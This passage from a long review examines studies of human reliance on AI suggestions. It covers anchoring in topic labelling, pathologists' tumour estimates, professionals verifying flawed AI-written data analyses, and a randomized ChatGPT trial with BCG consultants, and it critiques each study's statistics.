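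Other studies differ on whether suggestions save time. Choi and colleagues' experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions (225 words per minute against 96), although that average excludes one expert whom interruptions had slowed. Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers were no faster with suggestions, and the GPT-4 groups took longer on average, partly because they also had to answer a question about the suggestions' quality. Anchoring appeared in all three studies, so it doesn't seem to depend on people hurrying.

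### Why a warning may change so little

Analysts who saw the warning matched the model on 71.4 percent of topics, two percentage points less than those who saw suggestions alone. That difference would be about a ninth of the anchoring effect. But with so few analysts, the warning could have reduced anchoring considerably more, or made it worse. Two of the six analysts had read the warning in the first stage before working on plans without it in the second, which could have reduced the difference.

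The topic lists from the first stage also provide no evidence that the warning helped. Seven of the 11 topics on the warned pair's list overlapped with the AI's list of eight, compared with three of eight for the pair that had suggestions but no warning and four of 15 for the unaided pair. Each list came from only two people, so these differences may reflect who was in each pair.

Labeling the suggestions as AI-generated also made little difference. Some of Schroeder and colleagues' crowdworkers saw "Suggested tags from AI" above the list, while others saw only "Suggested tags". Overlap with GPT-4 was above 80 percent in both groups.

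People may ignore a general warning because following it takes more effort, and the warning doesn't make that effort any easier. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Unlike the topic labels, these figures were either right or wrong. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors, but telling people to be sceptical might not have the same effect.

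The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research showing that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract anchoring on a first suggestion. A notice at the top of the screen recommends such thinking but doesn't require it. Akter and colleagues likewise propose testing structured protocols and group discussion. The final topic list suggests why discussion might help, because five of its 13 topics, including attendance, had no counterpart on the AI's list.

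### Estimating tumour cells twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Laboratories need this percentage to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Experts usually estimate it by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

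The experiment had two rounds:

1. Each expert estimated the percentage in 20 images without help.
2. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI's estimate and gave a new answer.

In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was an image-recognition system, not a language model. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. The screen marked the cells the AI had detected and showed examples to explain its output.

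The first-round estimate stands in for what the expert would have said without the AI. The two-week gap made experts less likely to remember their first answers and defend them.

Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's estimate and F the final one, the normalized weight is:

|F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Like the ordinary weight, this weight is 0 if the expert doesn't change her estimate and 1 if she fully adopts the AI's. If her first estimate is 40 percent, the AI's estimate is 60 percent, and her final estimate is 50 percent, the weight is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average weight was 0.51.

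Normalization keeps every value between 0 and 1 but discards the direction of the change. Suppose the same expert ends at 30 percent, moving away from the AI. Her ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but her normalized weight is 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25, as if she had moved towards it. Rosbach and colleagues compare their result with typical weights of about 0.30 for advice in general and 0.45 for advice from algorithms. This comparison is unreliable because a change of mind in either direction raises the normalized figure.

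They also fitted a regression, which does keep the direction. It predicted the final estimate from the first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44).

Neither method fully isolates the AI's influence, because no group made a second estimate without the AI. Any change an expert would have made anyway counts towards the normalized weight. The regression can also overstate the AI's influence, because the expert's second estimate and the AI's both depend on the true percentage and would be related even if the AI's estimate stayed hidden. As an extreme case, suppose the first estimate, the second estimate and the AI's each equal the truth plus a small, independent error of the same typical size. The regression would then give the first estimate and the AI weights of about 0.5 each, even though the AI had no influence.

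Real experts have consistent habits, such as always estimating high, so the bias in the regression is probably smaller than that. The AI very likely had some effect, since average error fell from about 14 points in the first round to 12 in the second, but 0.51 is better read as an upper estimate of its pull.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

With the countdown running, the average normalized weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the AI's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues think people with less time rely more on advice to save mental effort. Hurried estimates may also be less consistent from one round to the next, which would raise both measures without extra reliance on the AI.

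More experienced experts had lower normalized weights. The average weight fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level experience scale, from under five years to over 15, although only two people were on the lowest level. It also fell by 0.03 with each extra point of confidence in an unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, though this result was borderline. It rose by 0.08 with each extra point of confidence in an aided estimate. Confidence might have led people to follow the AI, but seeing the AI agree with them might also have made them confident.

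Experience does not protect people from the influence of AI recommendations in every setting. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that these recommendations swayed experts' judgement as much as novices'.

### Rational updating or bias

Someone who moves towards good advice is behaving sensibly. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight on the advice is:

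(own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

Suppose an expert is typically off by 14 points. If the AI is equally accurate, she should move halfway to its estimate. If the AI is typically off by 7 points, she should move 80 percent of the way, and if it is typically off by 28, only 20 percent. An average weight of 0.51 could therefore be too high, too low or about right. Lower weights among experienced pathologists may be equally rational, because people who make smaller errors have less to gain from advice.

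The pathology study's images came with verified cell counts, so Rosbach and colleagues could split the estimates by whether the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first answer. The AI's weight was 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers conclude that experts gave poor advice less weight but could not disregard it.

The split probably exaggerates how well the experts could tell good advice from bad, because it puts their worst first estimates in the group where the AI did better. On a second look, experts would tend to correct an unusually bad estimate, which often means moving towards the AI's estimate whether or not they can see it. A weight of 0.30 on worse advice also doesn't prove bias, because the experts didn't know the true percentage and couldn't be sure which advice was worse.

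Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts' estimates switched sides of the 25 percent threshold that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. Experts switched to the AI's side in 67 of 560 aided estimates, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The 38 cases give the reported automation bias rate of 7 percent. This rate differs from the overreliance rate defined earlier because the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right. Still, the 38 cases show harm that is hidden by the improvement in average error.

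The topic study has no comparable standard. Akter and colleagues treat the human-only labels as the truth, so they count every move towards the model as a move away from it, but a suggestion might also remind an analyst of a topic she had overlooked. The warning doesn't show which happened, because a careful analyst could have rechecked the labels as instructed and still agreed with them. To find out, independent experts could have compared the aided and unaided labels without knowing which were which, or the researchers could have planted wrong labels and counted how many the analysts kept.

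Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in how people judge. In an experiment with 290 participants, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two situations apart from how much evidence they require before deciding. With recommendations, participants required less evidence and made different kinds of errors, but their overall performance stayed the same.

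### Do the results apply to choosing a statistical method?

There are good reasons to expect a similar pull. When the data are text, choosing topics is part of the analysis plan because it determines what the researcher will count. As with covariates, more than one choice of topics can be defensible. Choi and colleagues' experts also had to list their topics before they labelled anything. The two who worked without AI suggestions ended with a combined list of 27 topics, while the two who had suggestions ended with 12, mostly by merging or deleting the model's topics. An analyst who starts from a suggested list of covariates might edit it in the same way and never think of the ones it omits.

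A tumour percentage is much less like an analysis plan. It has a right answer and a scale, so an expert can move halfway towards the AI's estimate, and the average of two imperfect estimates often improves on both. An analyst can't move 44 percent of the way from a logistic model to a Poisson model. A plan's choices also depend on one another. In the football data, switching to a Poisson model turns the outcome into a count and requires a decision about how to account for the number of matches. Accepting one suggestion could change several later choices, or the analyst might reject it because it doesn't fit the rest of her plan. A weight of advice calculated one choice at a time would miss both effects.

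Analysts also have time and tools that the participants lacked. The pathologists made 20 quick estimates in each round, and the school analysts spent about six minutes on a plan. An analyst choosing a model can read about it, check its assumptions and run the alternative. Doing this should weaken anchoring, but the warning study gives little reason to think that simply telling analysts to be critical will make them do it.

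The effect, then, probably has the same direction for analysis plans, but the numbers do not apply to them. To measure the effect for plans, researchers could give analysts a question for which a logistic model and a Poisson model are both defensible, and suggest the logistic model to a random half and the Poisson model to the rest. If each group favoured the model it had seen, the quality of the advice could not explain the difference.

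## How professionals checked AI-written analyses for errors: the 2024 verification study

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) asked 22 professionals to check AI-written analyses, most of which contained errors. In 41 of 52 attempts, the participant started with how the AI had done the work and focused mainly on the data only later, if at all. One participant used the AI's own explanation to work out what the result should look like, found that the result matched, and approved a wrong answer.

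Ken Gu also led the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which analysts received advice while they were still planning. In the 2024 study, the AI had already chosen the steps, run them and reported a result, and analysts had to check whether the analysis was correct.

### The participants and their tasks

All 22 participants worked at one large software company. Ten were program managers, four were software engineers, and only two had the job title of data scientist or data analyst (one each). Half of them mainly used spreadsheets. Thirteen said they were at most somewhat comfortable with programming, and one had never written code. They had less technical training than the analysts in the Wizard-of-Oz study, but they may be more typical of the people who ask an AI for an analysis at work.

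To get realistic errors, Gu and colleagues collected them from real AI output. They started with 660 questions about 70 datasets from ARCADE, a collection of questions and correct solutions written by data scientists. They gave the questions to GPT-4 and sampled 50 of the more complex ones that it got wrong. They then gave those 50 to Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs Python code and explains its steps, and it got 22 wrong. The final set had a tutorial and ten main tasks, eight with errors and two without.

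Participants imagined that an intern had asked an AI assistant a question and was unsure about the answer. They had to decide whether the answer solved the original problem and, if not, say why. A side panel described the goal in more detail than the intern's question did and explained what each column of the dataset meant. Each session lasted about an hour, including about 40 minutes for the tasks. Each participant completed one to four tasks, which produced 52 verification episodes, 39 of them on a flawed analysis.

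The researchers built the interface for the study. Its main panel showed the AI's explanation, with buttons that revealed the code. Gu and colleagues call the explanation, code and comments "procedure artifacts". A second panel showed the "data artifacts": the original table, the intermediate tables that the AI's code produced, the result table and a visual summary of each. Participants could sort and filter the tables. Code Interpreter did not offer such easy access to the data, so participants had better tools for checking than most users at the time.

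### One task worked through: five units or two products

In one task, a company that sells online wanted to know how many different products bought in November were returned, because returns may point to quality problems. Each row of the data recorded one order for one product, with its date, product code, quantity and status. An intern asked the AI, "How many items purchased within the month of November were returned to seller?"

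The correct analysis has three steps:

1. Keep only the orders placed in November.
2. Of these, keep only the orders that customers returned. Two orders remain.
3. Count the different product codes. The answer is 2.

(The paper's own account of the second step names delivered orders, which is evidently a slip.)

The AI added up the quantities instead of counting the products, and answered 5. Its code ran without problems, and 5 is the correct number of returned units, but the AI misinterpreted "items." Someone can notice this mistake only by comparing the answer with the company's goal. Counting orders would also have given the correct answer, 2, but only because the two returned orders were for different products.

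### What kinds of error participants noticed

Gu and colleagues sort the errors into misreadings of the question, misreadings of the data and wrong calculations. Their appendix lists the steps of each episode in order, including whether the participant noticed an issue that might affect the result. The last column of the table below comes from counting those entries.

| Type of error | What the AI did | Episodes in which the participant noticed an issue |
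|---|---|---|
| Question | Counted returned units instead of products; compared the lowest single air fares instead of the lowest average fares | 5 of 10 |
| Data | Left "Nivea Men" out of a list of Nivea products; took a column that merely flagged 2021 for the hotels' rank in that year; ignored valid television frequencies stored in other columns | 13 of 14 |
| Calculation | Kept films with invalid budgets when ranking returns on investment; calculated percentages in the wrong direction | 6 of 10 |
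| Data and calculation | Filtered flights in the wrong order and counted bookings as flights | 4 of 5 |
| No error | Answered two questions correctly | 6 of 13 |

Participants noticed something wrong in nearly every episode with a data error, but in only half of those where the AI had misread the question. A missing brand or a strange column is visible in a table, whereas all the tables can look reasonable when the AI has answered the wrong question. However, there were too few episodes to establish this difference, and the tasks also varied in difficulty and in how clearly the AI had explained itself.

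One of the calculation errors may not have been an error. The intern asked for the number of shows in each language as a percentage of all shows in the genre, so the percentages within a genre should add up to 100. According to the paper's summary of the task, the AI made the mistake of calculating these percentages. Either the detailed goal differed from the intern's question, or the summary swaps the correct calculation with the AI's. A finance manager who checked this analysis said that percentages adding up to 100 would be reassuring. That is a sensible test, but it doesn't show whether the AI used the right total.

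### Why the study gives no detection rate

Readers cannot work out from the published results how many of the 39 errors participants correctly identified. Most of the sequences in the appendix end with "Confirm", but that label covers both deciding that the analysis has an error and deciding that it has none. Participants also answered a short survey after each task about whether they thought the AI was wrong and why, but Gu and colleagues do not publish a tally of those answers.

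Participants noticed an issue in 28 of the 39 flawed analyses (72 percent), which is the closest available figure for how often they correctly identified an error. The two can differ because a participant may notice something harmless and miss the real mistake, or notice the mistake and then decide that it doesn't matter. One of the 28 episodes also ended without a verdict. If nobody identified an error without first noticing an issue, participants correctly identified errors in at most 27 of the 39 analyses (69 percent), and the number could have been much lower.

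Participants also noticed issues in 6 of the 13 correct analyses, or 46 percent, which is 26 percentage points lower than the rate for incorrect analyses. The difference suggests that they could tell good analyses from bad to some extent, but it could be due to chance, because the 95 percent margin of error would be about 31 points either way even if all the episodes had been independent.

A full tally of verdicts would need the same comparison. Because three quarters of the episodes contained an error, a participant who rejected every analysis without reading it would have caught all 39 errors and been right 75 percent of the time.

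### Starting with the procedure, then turning to the data

Gu and colleagues watched the recordings and labelled each stage of an episode as procedure-oriented if the participant mainly wanted to know what the AI had done, or data-oriented if they mainly wanted to know whether the data made sense.

In 35 of the 41 episodes that began with the procedure, the participant used the tables from the start to follow or test the AI's steps, so these episodes were not necessarily superficial. The other six began with the explanation and code alone.

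The layout probably encouraged this order, because the explanation was the first thing participants saw in the main panel. Professional habits also influenced how participants checked the analyses. A software engineer just asked to "look at the code", and another compared the task to a code review. Some people who didn't know Python translated the steps into a language they did know. Others were unsure of their conclusions because they had a limited understanding of the code.

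Participants noticed 38 issues in all, including two in each of four episodes. For seven issues, they went straight to a verdict. They investigated the other 31 further, next looking mainly at the data in 17 cases and mainly at the procedure in 14.

The figure of 17 somewhat overstates how often people changed direction, because in four of those cases they were already focusing on the data. There were 25 cases in which someone who had been following the procedure noticed a problem and kept investigating, and in 13 of them, about half, the person turned to the data.

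Some errors took no programming to find. One participant saw "Jurassic World" in a list meant to contain only Bollywood films. Another thought 2,800 flights a day sounded like too many for one city and checked how the AI had counted them. A third went through the original table of groceries and found "Nivea Men" products the AI had missed.

Participants noticed an issue in 24 of the 31 flawed analyses where they started with the procedure, and in four of the eight where they started with the data. Eight cases are too few for a comparison, and participants chose their own starting point, but the results do not suggest that starting with the procedure is the weaker method. The two wrong conclusions that Gu and colleagues describe in detail both came from participants who had started with the data.

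### The circular check

One of those two participants, a program manager with ten years' experience who worked with spreadsheets every day, was given the November returns question. The participant went through the original orders by hand, then used the AI's explanation and code to predict the result. The result table matched the prediction, and the participant concluded that the AI was right.

Part of this work was careful. The explanation and code described adding up the quantities of returned orders, and anyone who follows that procedure will get 5, as the AI did. The agreement shows that the code did what the explanation described, but not whether units were the right thing to count.

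The value of a match depends on how likely it would be if the analysis were wrong:

Strength of a match = Pr(match, given that the AI is right) ÷ Pr(match, given that the AI is wrong)

If an analyst bases the expected result on the AI's procedure, and the only possible error is in that procedure, the actual result will match the expectation whether or not the procedure is correct. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the match should not make the analyst any more confident.

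Suppose instead that an analyst works out her own answer from the goal. Before checking, she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the AI is right. Her answer will match the AI's 90 percent of the time if the AI is right, because she sometimes makes mistakes of her own, and 10 percent of the time if it is wrong, because she sometimes makes the same mistake. A match is therefore 9 times as likely when the AI is right, and it should raise her confidence from 60 to 93 percent. If the answers differ, her confidence should fall to 14 percent.

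Now suppose she reads the AI's explanation before doing her own calculation, and as a result makes the same mistake 80 percent of the time when the AI is wrong. The ratio drops to about 1.1, and a match should raise her confidence only to 63 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how anchoring can make a check almost useless without the analyst noticing, because she does the same amount of work and gets the same reassuring match.

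The study cannot show that anchoring caused the program manager's mistake. Gu and colleagues did not record what participants would have calculated before seeing the AI's work, and this participant might have read "items" as units anyway. The researchers attribute the mistake to overconfidence from relying on the AI's procedure when checking the data.

The other participant, a software engineer with 15 years' experience, checked the analysis of incoming flights. At first the engineer was sceptical because the result table contained too little information. After exploring the data while consulting the AI's explanation and code, the engineer wrongly decided that the result "looked more or less correct", so being able to read the code was evidently not enough to prevent the mistake. The engineer did notice a problem in the other flight task, where the AI's code ignored the time of day when it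 calculated the lowest prices.

In this study, the AI's code produced the intermediate tables as well as the result, so looking at those tables was not an independent check. An early mistake would carry through all of them and leave them consistent with one another. Only the original table was unaffected by the AI's choices. Three participants were unsure which parts of the interface might contain AI errors.

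Four participants in the verification study deliberately compared the AI's explanation with its code. This check is circular, but it can catch code that departs from the explanation, much as one of the clinical data agent's scripts departed from its plan.

### What an independent check looks like

For the returns question, an independent check starts from the company's goal. Before reading the AI's explanation, the analyst would write down what she is counting, which is different products. She would then filter the original table for returned November orders, count the different product codes and compare her answer of 2 with the AI's 5. After that, she would read the AI's procedure to find where the two analyses differ. The study's interface had all the tools she would need.

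She could also catch this error without calculating the answer. Each row covers only one product, so two returned orders cannot contain five different products. Such a limit is often easier to work out than the answer itself, and it helps with datasets too large to go through by hand. However, this check would miss wrong answers that fall within the limit.

A data analyst in the study took a similar approach to finding the cheapest time of day to fly to Chennai with each airline. The analyst worked out their own steps before inspecting the AI's, and saw that the AI never calculated an average price. It had compared the lowest single fares, so one unusually cheap ticket could make an expensive time of day look cheap. The analyst might have missed this mistake by only following the AI's steps.

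Independent expectations can also be wrong. In a task about actors and directors, a program manager with a background in finance spent a long time comparing tables and estimated how many rows a merged table should have. The actual number was different, so the participant became suspicious, even though the AI's answer was correct. False alarms like this take time to resolve and are hard to avoid, because a check that never raised one would probably miss many incorrect analyses.

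Gu and colleagues recommend that analysts use several different quick checks, because a plausible pattern can come from bad data. They also recommend that assistants always state their assumptions, and a later experiment went further by letting analysts edit them. In the hotel task, the AI stated its assumption that the "2021" column held each hotel's rank that year. Participants could compare this with a column description from outside the AI's analysis, and five of the six noticed an issue. Gu and colleagues observed that people often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions clearly, but they did not vary this systematically.

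### Conditions that helped or hindered the participants

Participants were probably more alert than people are in ordinary use. The researchers warned them that the AI might have used the wrong information or misunderstood the question. Everyone then worked through a tutorial with a deliberate error, included to make them vigilant, in which the AI had sorted age ranges as text instead of by age. Participants also knew that someone was watching, and the researchers regularly prompted them to explain what they were doing. Analysts have less reason to check closely when they face a deadline and their assistant has recently been reliable.

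Other conditions made checking harder. Participants had not chosen the questions or collected the data, and they had less than an hour to understand several unfamiliar datasets. An analyst who knows her company's orders might see at once that five returned products was too many. But participants also had help that she would usually lack, including a written description of every column and intermediate tables that expert data scientists had approved for the task.

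Gu and colleagues also did not let participants ask the AI follow-up questions, so that skill at writing prompts would not affect the results. Outside the study, an analyst could ask whether the 5 referred to units or products, and a correct reply would expose the mistake. But she would first have to suspect that the distinction mattered. If she only asked the AI to explain its answer again, it might describe the same wrong procedure more clearly, and she might accept it again.

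The AI responses date from 2023, and newer systems may make fewer of these mistakes. Gu and colleagues argue that some will persist with any model because everyday language can be ambiguous. The returns question supports their argument, since even a more capable system could misinterpret "items" unless it prompted the user to clarify the word.

### Checking the choice of a statistical method

The tasks were mainly filtering, grouping and counting. Gu and colleagues left statistical modelling to future research, so their results do not show how well people would spot a poorly chosen regression or control variable.

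The two misread questions come closest to such choices. Deciding whether to count units or products is part of an analysis plan because it determines how quality is measured. But participants could check the AI's answer against the goal description, which specified what the company wanted. No such description exists for many choices in a plan, such as the football teams' covariates.

Analysts can also easily make a circular check when choosing between methods. Suppose an assistant recommends logistic regression for the football data because the method suits yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst checks the data, sees that in most rows a player either did or did not receive a red card, and accepts the recommendation. She has confirmed the assistant's reason without considering whether a Poisson model would also be reasonable.

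To make that check independent, she would have to list the models she considers reasonable before reading the recommendation, then fit more than one. She would then learn whether her conclusion depends on the model the assistant suggested. Unlike with the returned products, she could not look up the correct answer in the original table.

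## Non-specialists doing data science with ChatGPT: the randomized trial at Boston Consulting Group

Trained analysts can check a doubtful suggestion, even if they often don't, but someone who has never fitted a model may be unable to. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomized trial with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), few of whom had much experience of data science. With ChatGPT, the consultants did much better on three data-science tasks, including correcting an analysis plan ChatGPT had written. When they later had to answer questions without it, they did no better than a control group.

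### Who took part

BCG emailed all its current consultants an invitation to a study about learning new skills with generative AI. The researchers randomly assigned 986 of those who registered to two equal groups. (A table in the paper prints the total as 983, but its two groups of 493 add up to 986.) Of these, 573 began the experiment and 487 submitted work for both of their tasks. The company's own report on the trial, *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), gives the number of consultants as 480. That figure counts only people who finished, so it is comparable to the 487.

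The participants were beginners at data science but used to working with numbers. More than 60 percent had never coded or knew only the basics, although over a quarter did some coding at work. About three quarters had a master's degree or doctorate, and roughly four in ten already used ChatGPT every day at work.

One group used GPT-4 through the business version of ChatGPT, which could also run code, after 15 to 20 minutes of training in prompting it for technical problems. The control group agreed to work without ChatGPT and trained for the same length of time in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person did two of the three tasks, chosen at random, with up to 90 minutes for each. To encourage effort, the organisers promised to tell the people handling participants' career development who placed in the top half of each group.

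For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the same kind of work without AI. The table below sets their average score to zero, so −14 means 14 percentage points below that average. The intervals are based on the standard errors in the paper.

| Task | Control group | ChatGPT group | Difference (95% interval) | ChatGPT group's gap to data scientists (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 (42 to 56) | −30 to +2 |
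| Statistical understanding | −32 | −12 | 20 (15 to 25) | −21 to −4 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 (9 to 25) | −31 to −21 |

About half of the people assigned to the trial never finished it. Wiles and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout at any single stage, but of everyone assigned, 53 percent of the ChatGPT group finished and 46 percent of the control group did, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. The results understate ChatGPT's benefit if weaker participants were more likely to quit without it, and overstate the benefit if stronger participants were. All three effects remain significant after the researchers adjust for dropout. The seven-point gap in completion could change the two smaller effects by several points, but it could not produce the 49-point effect.

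### Coding: most steps right, few answers right

In the coding task, participants wrote Python code to clean and merge two sales datasets and find the five customers with the highest average in a given period. They received detailed guidelines for handling missing, junk and duplicate values, so ChatGPT mostly helped with execution.

The score is the share of ten steps that a participant got right, weighted by difficulty. ChatGPT users reached 86 percent of the data scientists' benchmark, and the control group reached 37 percent. Among people who had never written code, Sack and colleagues report 84 and 29 percent. Many in the control group got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first few fields.

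The trial's public registration, *Upskilling in Data Science with GenAI* (Abbadi, 2024), listed a stricter outcome, whether the final answer was right. Only five of the 167 ChatGPT users who submitted code got it entirely right, and none of the 133 people in the control group did. Wiles and colleagues switched to counting steps because so few people succeeded. That is a reasonable way to measure progress in 90 minutes, but a manager who asked for the top five customers would have received a wrong list from 97 percent of these ChatGPT users. The paper does not report how many data scientists got the whole answer right, which would show how much the task's difficulty contributed to the failures.

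The ChatGPT users' remaining errors were concentrated in handling missing and duplicate values, where they fell 20 points short, compared with about 6 points in the first stage of cleaning and 8 points in merging and filtering. Code that drops the wrong rows usually runs without an error message, as it did when the clinical data agent dropped 184 eyes from the data.

The trial compared the ChatGPT group with only about 31 data scientists, too few to show that the two groups were equally good at coding. Wiles and colleagues describe the ChatGPT group as performing as well as the data scientists because the interval for the gap includes zero, but the interval also includes a 30-point shortfall for the ChatGPT group.

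### Correcting a plan that ChatGPT had written

The statistical task comes closest to reviewing a suggested analysis plan. Participants saw five rows of data about couples who had bought a home together, with their ages, incomes, neighbourhood, the price and whether they had taken out a mortgage. They were to imagine asking ChatGPT how to predict the last of these from the rest. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*, reproduce the plan, which recommends a logistic regression and four steps:

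1. Explore and clean the data, deal with outliers, and fill in or remove missing values.
2. Split the rows into a training set and a test set.
3. Fit the model to the training set.
4. Evaluate it on the test set with several measures, including accuracy.

Participants then had to choose suitable methods for the first step, identify the problem that made several measures necessary and the step it affected, and say whether they would change the order.

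The order of these steps has a flaw that is easy to miss. If an analyst fills in missing ages with the average of all the rows before splitting them, the training set will contain a little information from the test set, so the model may look better on the test than it would on new couples. She should split the rows first and calculate the average from the training set alone.

The many measures are probably there because of imbalance. Four of the five sample couples had a mortgage. If 90 percent of all couples did, a model that always predicted a mortgage would be 90 percent accurate without having learned anything. A random split might also leave too few couples without a mortgage in the test set to evaluate the model properly.

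One later question was why a decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, might do badly even on the data used to build it. Others were what was wrong with a regression whose errors formed a pattern, and which route a manager should choose in the search for a missing delivery truck. The control group could search Google and the other participants could consult ChatGPT, but everyone was instructed not to paste in the questions.

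| Part of the task | Control group | Gain with ChatGPT (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in statistical reasoning | −42 | 39 (23 to 55) |
| Reading plots and choosing a classifier | −38 | 19 (13 to 24) |
| Probability | −22 | 7 (1 to 13) |

The control group's result of −42 is the trial's most direct evidence about how well non-specialists judge statistical output on their own. The group did poorly even though its members could search the web and the questions pointed to possible errors, such as steps in the wrong order. An ordinary chat doesn't include questions that prompt users to check for such errors.

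With ChatGPT, participants almost closed the gap, but their scores reflect the person and the tool together. A consultant could ask ChatGPT whether to fill in missing values before splitting the data, copy the reply and earn the same marks as someone who understood it. GPT-4 evidently helped people find faults in a plan that ChatGPT had written, once a question had directed them there. The task did not test whether they would have looked for the faults without being asked.

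The task doesn't measure anchoring or overreliance either. Both groups saw the same plan, so no group chose its own steps, and nobody had to decide whether to adopt the plan.

The grading adds some uncertainty to the 39-point gain. Wiles and colleagues used another version of GPT-4 to mark the free-text answers, including those about the order of the steps and the need for several measures. A GPT-4 grader might favour answers written with GPT-4's help, or accept mistakes that it would make itself. The researchers say that a data scientist rigorously validated the marking, but they don't report how often the data scientist and GPT-4 agreed.

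ChatGPT also saved no time on the statistical task. Its users took 2 minutes longer than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance, though they finished the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner and the coding task about 9 minutes sooner. People still have to read and think about a plan to evaluate it, whoever wrote it.

### Choosing a model for football matches

In the prediction task, participants had to choose the method themselves. They received the dates, teams, venues, tournaments and scores of international football matches. They had to rate how predictable each match was and identify the most surprising result, supposedly for an investment strategy. They submitted a description of their method and a table with a predictability score for each match.

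An analyst could define predictability in many ways. She might compare each result with the teams' past records, or train a model to forecast the winner and see how confident it was. Because no single answer is correct, Wiles and colleagues compared participants' scores with those that the data scientists had submitted:

Loss = (1 ÷ n) × Σ |participant's score for match i − data scientist's score for match i|

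Here n is the number of matches, and the scores are first put on a common scale. Each participant's result is the loss against the closest answer from a data scientist. The average loss was 0.26 with ChatGPT and 0.43 without it.

This rule scores answers by their resemblance to a specialist's, so a sound but unusual method could score badly. It also makes the data scientists look better than they should, because each one's own answer is among the benchmark answers. A fairer standard would be the distance from each data scientist's answer to the nearest colleague's. If that distance averaged 0.15, for example, the ChatGPT group's shortfall would be 11 points instead of 26.

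The researchers also scored how participants approached the task. They gave more points for machine learning than for simpler methods, and the most points for defining predictability with a z-score, which counts how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. ChatGPT users scored 13 points higher on this measure (95 percent interval 4 to 22). According to Sack and colleagues, they were also 15 points more likely to choose machine-learning methods and apply them properly.

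That 15-point difference from people who worked without suggestions is a change in the analysis plan, and it is the trial's closest result to an anchoring effect. But the published results don't show whether people followed ChatGPT's suggestions because they were persuaded or because it was convenient. The Wizard-of-Oz study has the same limitation, since most of its planning suggestions came with code.

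They also don't show whether ChatGPT users' methods became more alike. The same rise in the use of machine learning could make methods more or less alike, depending on the starting rate. If use had risen from 10 to 25 percent, the chance that two randomly chosen people had made the same choice about using it would have fallen from 82 to 62.5 percent. If use had risen from 60 to 75 percent, that chance would have increased from 52 to 62.5 percent. Wiles and colleagues could have checked whether methods became more alike, since everyone described a method and submitted a table of scores, but they don't report how far apart those tables were within each group.

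### Poor advice and misplaced confidence

All three tasks were designed so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. Sack and colleagues write that ChatGPT was likely to misunderstand the goal of the prediction task if someone pasted in the whole text, and that its users were therefore "more likely to be led astray" than the control group. They give no figure for this, and the ChatGPT group did better on average. ChatGPT can have misled more people and still raised the average if a minority went badly wrong while most people gained. Without a record of the advice each person received and what they did with it, it is impossible to calculate how often people followed bad advice.

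The evidence that participants misjudged ChatGPT is firmer. After the tasks, both groups estimated how likely GPT-4 was to answer each of seven questions correctly. GPT-4 could usually answer three of them, such as one about a past Super Bowl, but could almost never answer the other four, such as one about the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. Before the experiment, the two groups were about equally confident in GPT-4.

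| Average confidence that GPT-4 would be right | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions it could usually answer | 74% | 77% |
| Four questions it almost never answered | 70% | 77% |

These averages combine the paper's results for the individual questions. The control group could barely tell the two kinds apart, and the ChatGPT group couldn't do it at all. Wiles and colleagues had expected practice to help people learn the tool's limits, but three hours or less of mostly successful use seems to have raised their confidence generally. The questions had little to do with data analysis, though, so participants may have had a better sense of what GPT-4 could do on the tasks they had just finished.

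Confidence in the tool is also different from confidence in one's own work. The registration listed people's beliefs about their ability to do data science as an outcome, but Wiles and colleagues don't report it. In an article for business readers, *GenAI as an ‘exoskeleton’*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2024) write that 70 percent of participants said generative AI gave them more confidence in their professional abilities. One consultant with no coding experience told the researchers, "I feel that I’ve become a coder now". To show that people misjudged their work, the researchers would have had to ask each person how sure they were of a particular answer and compare that with the answer's score.

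### What remained without the tool

After the tasks, all participants answered five questions on coding, probability and machine learning, and were told not to use ChatGPT. The differences between the groups were close to zero on three questions and borderline significant on the other two, one favoring each group. On the coding question, 35 percent of people in each group answered correctly, although ChatGPT users had just scored 49 points higher on a coding task.

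On one machine-learning question, people in the control group who had done the prediction task were 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those who hadn't. Among ChatGPT users, the task made no such difference. People who worked through the task with Google may have learned something that ChatGPT users missed. But this was one of several results the researchers tested, and it did not appear on the other questions.

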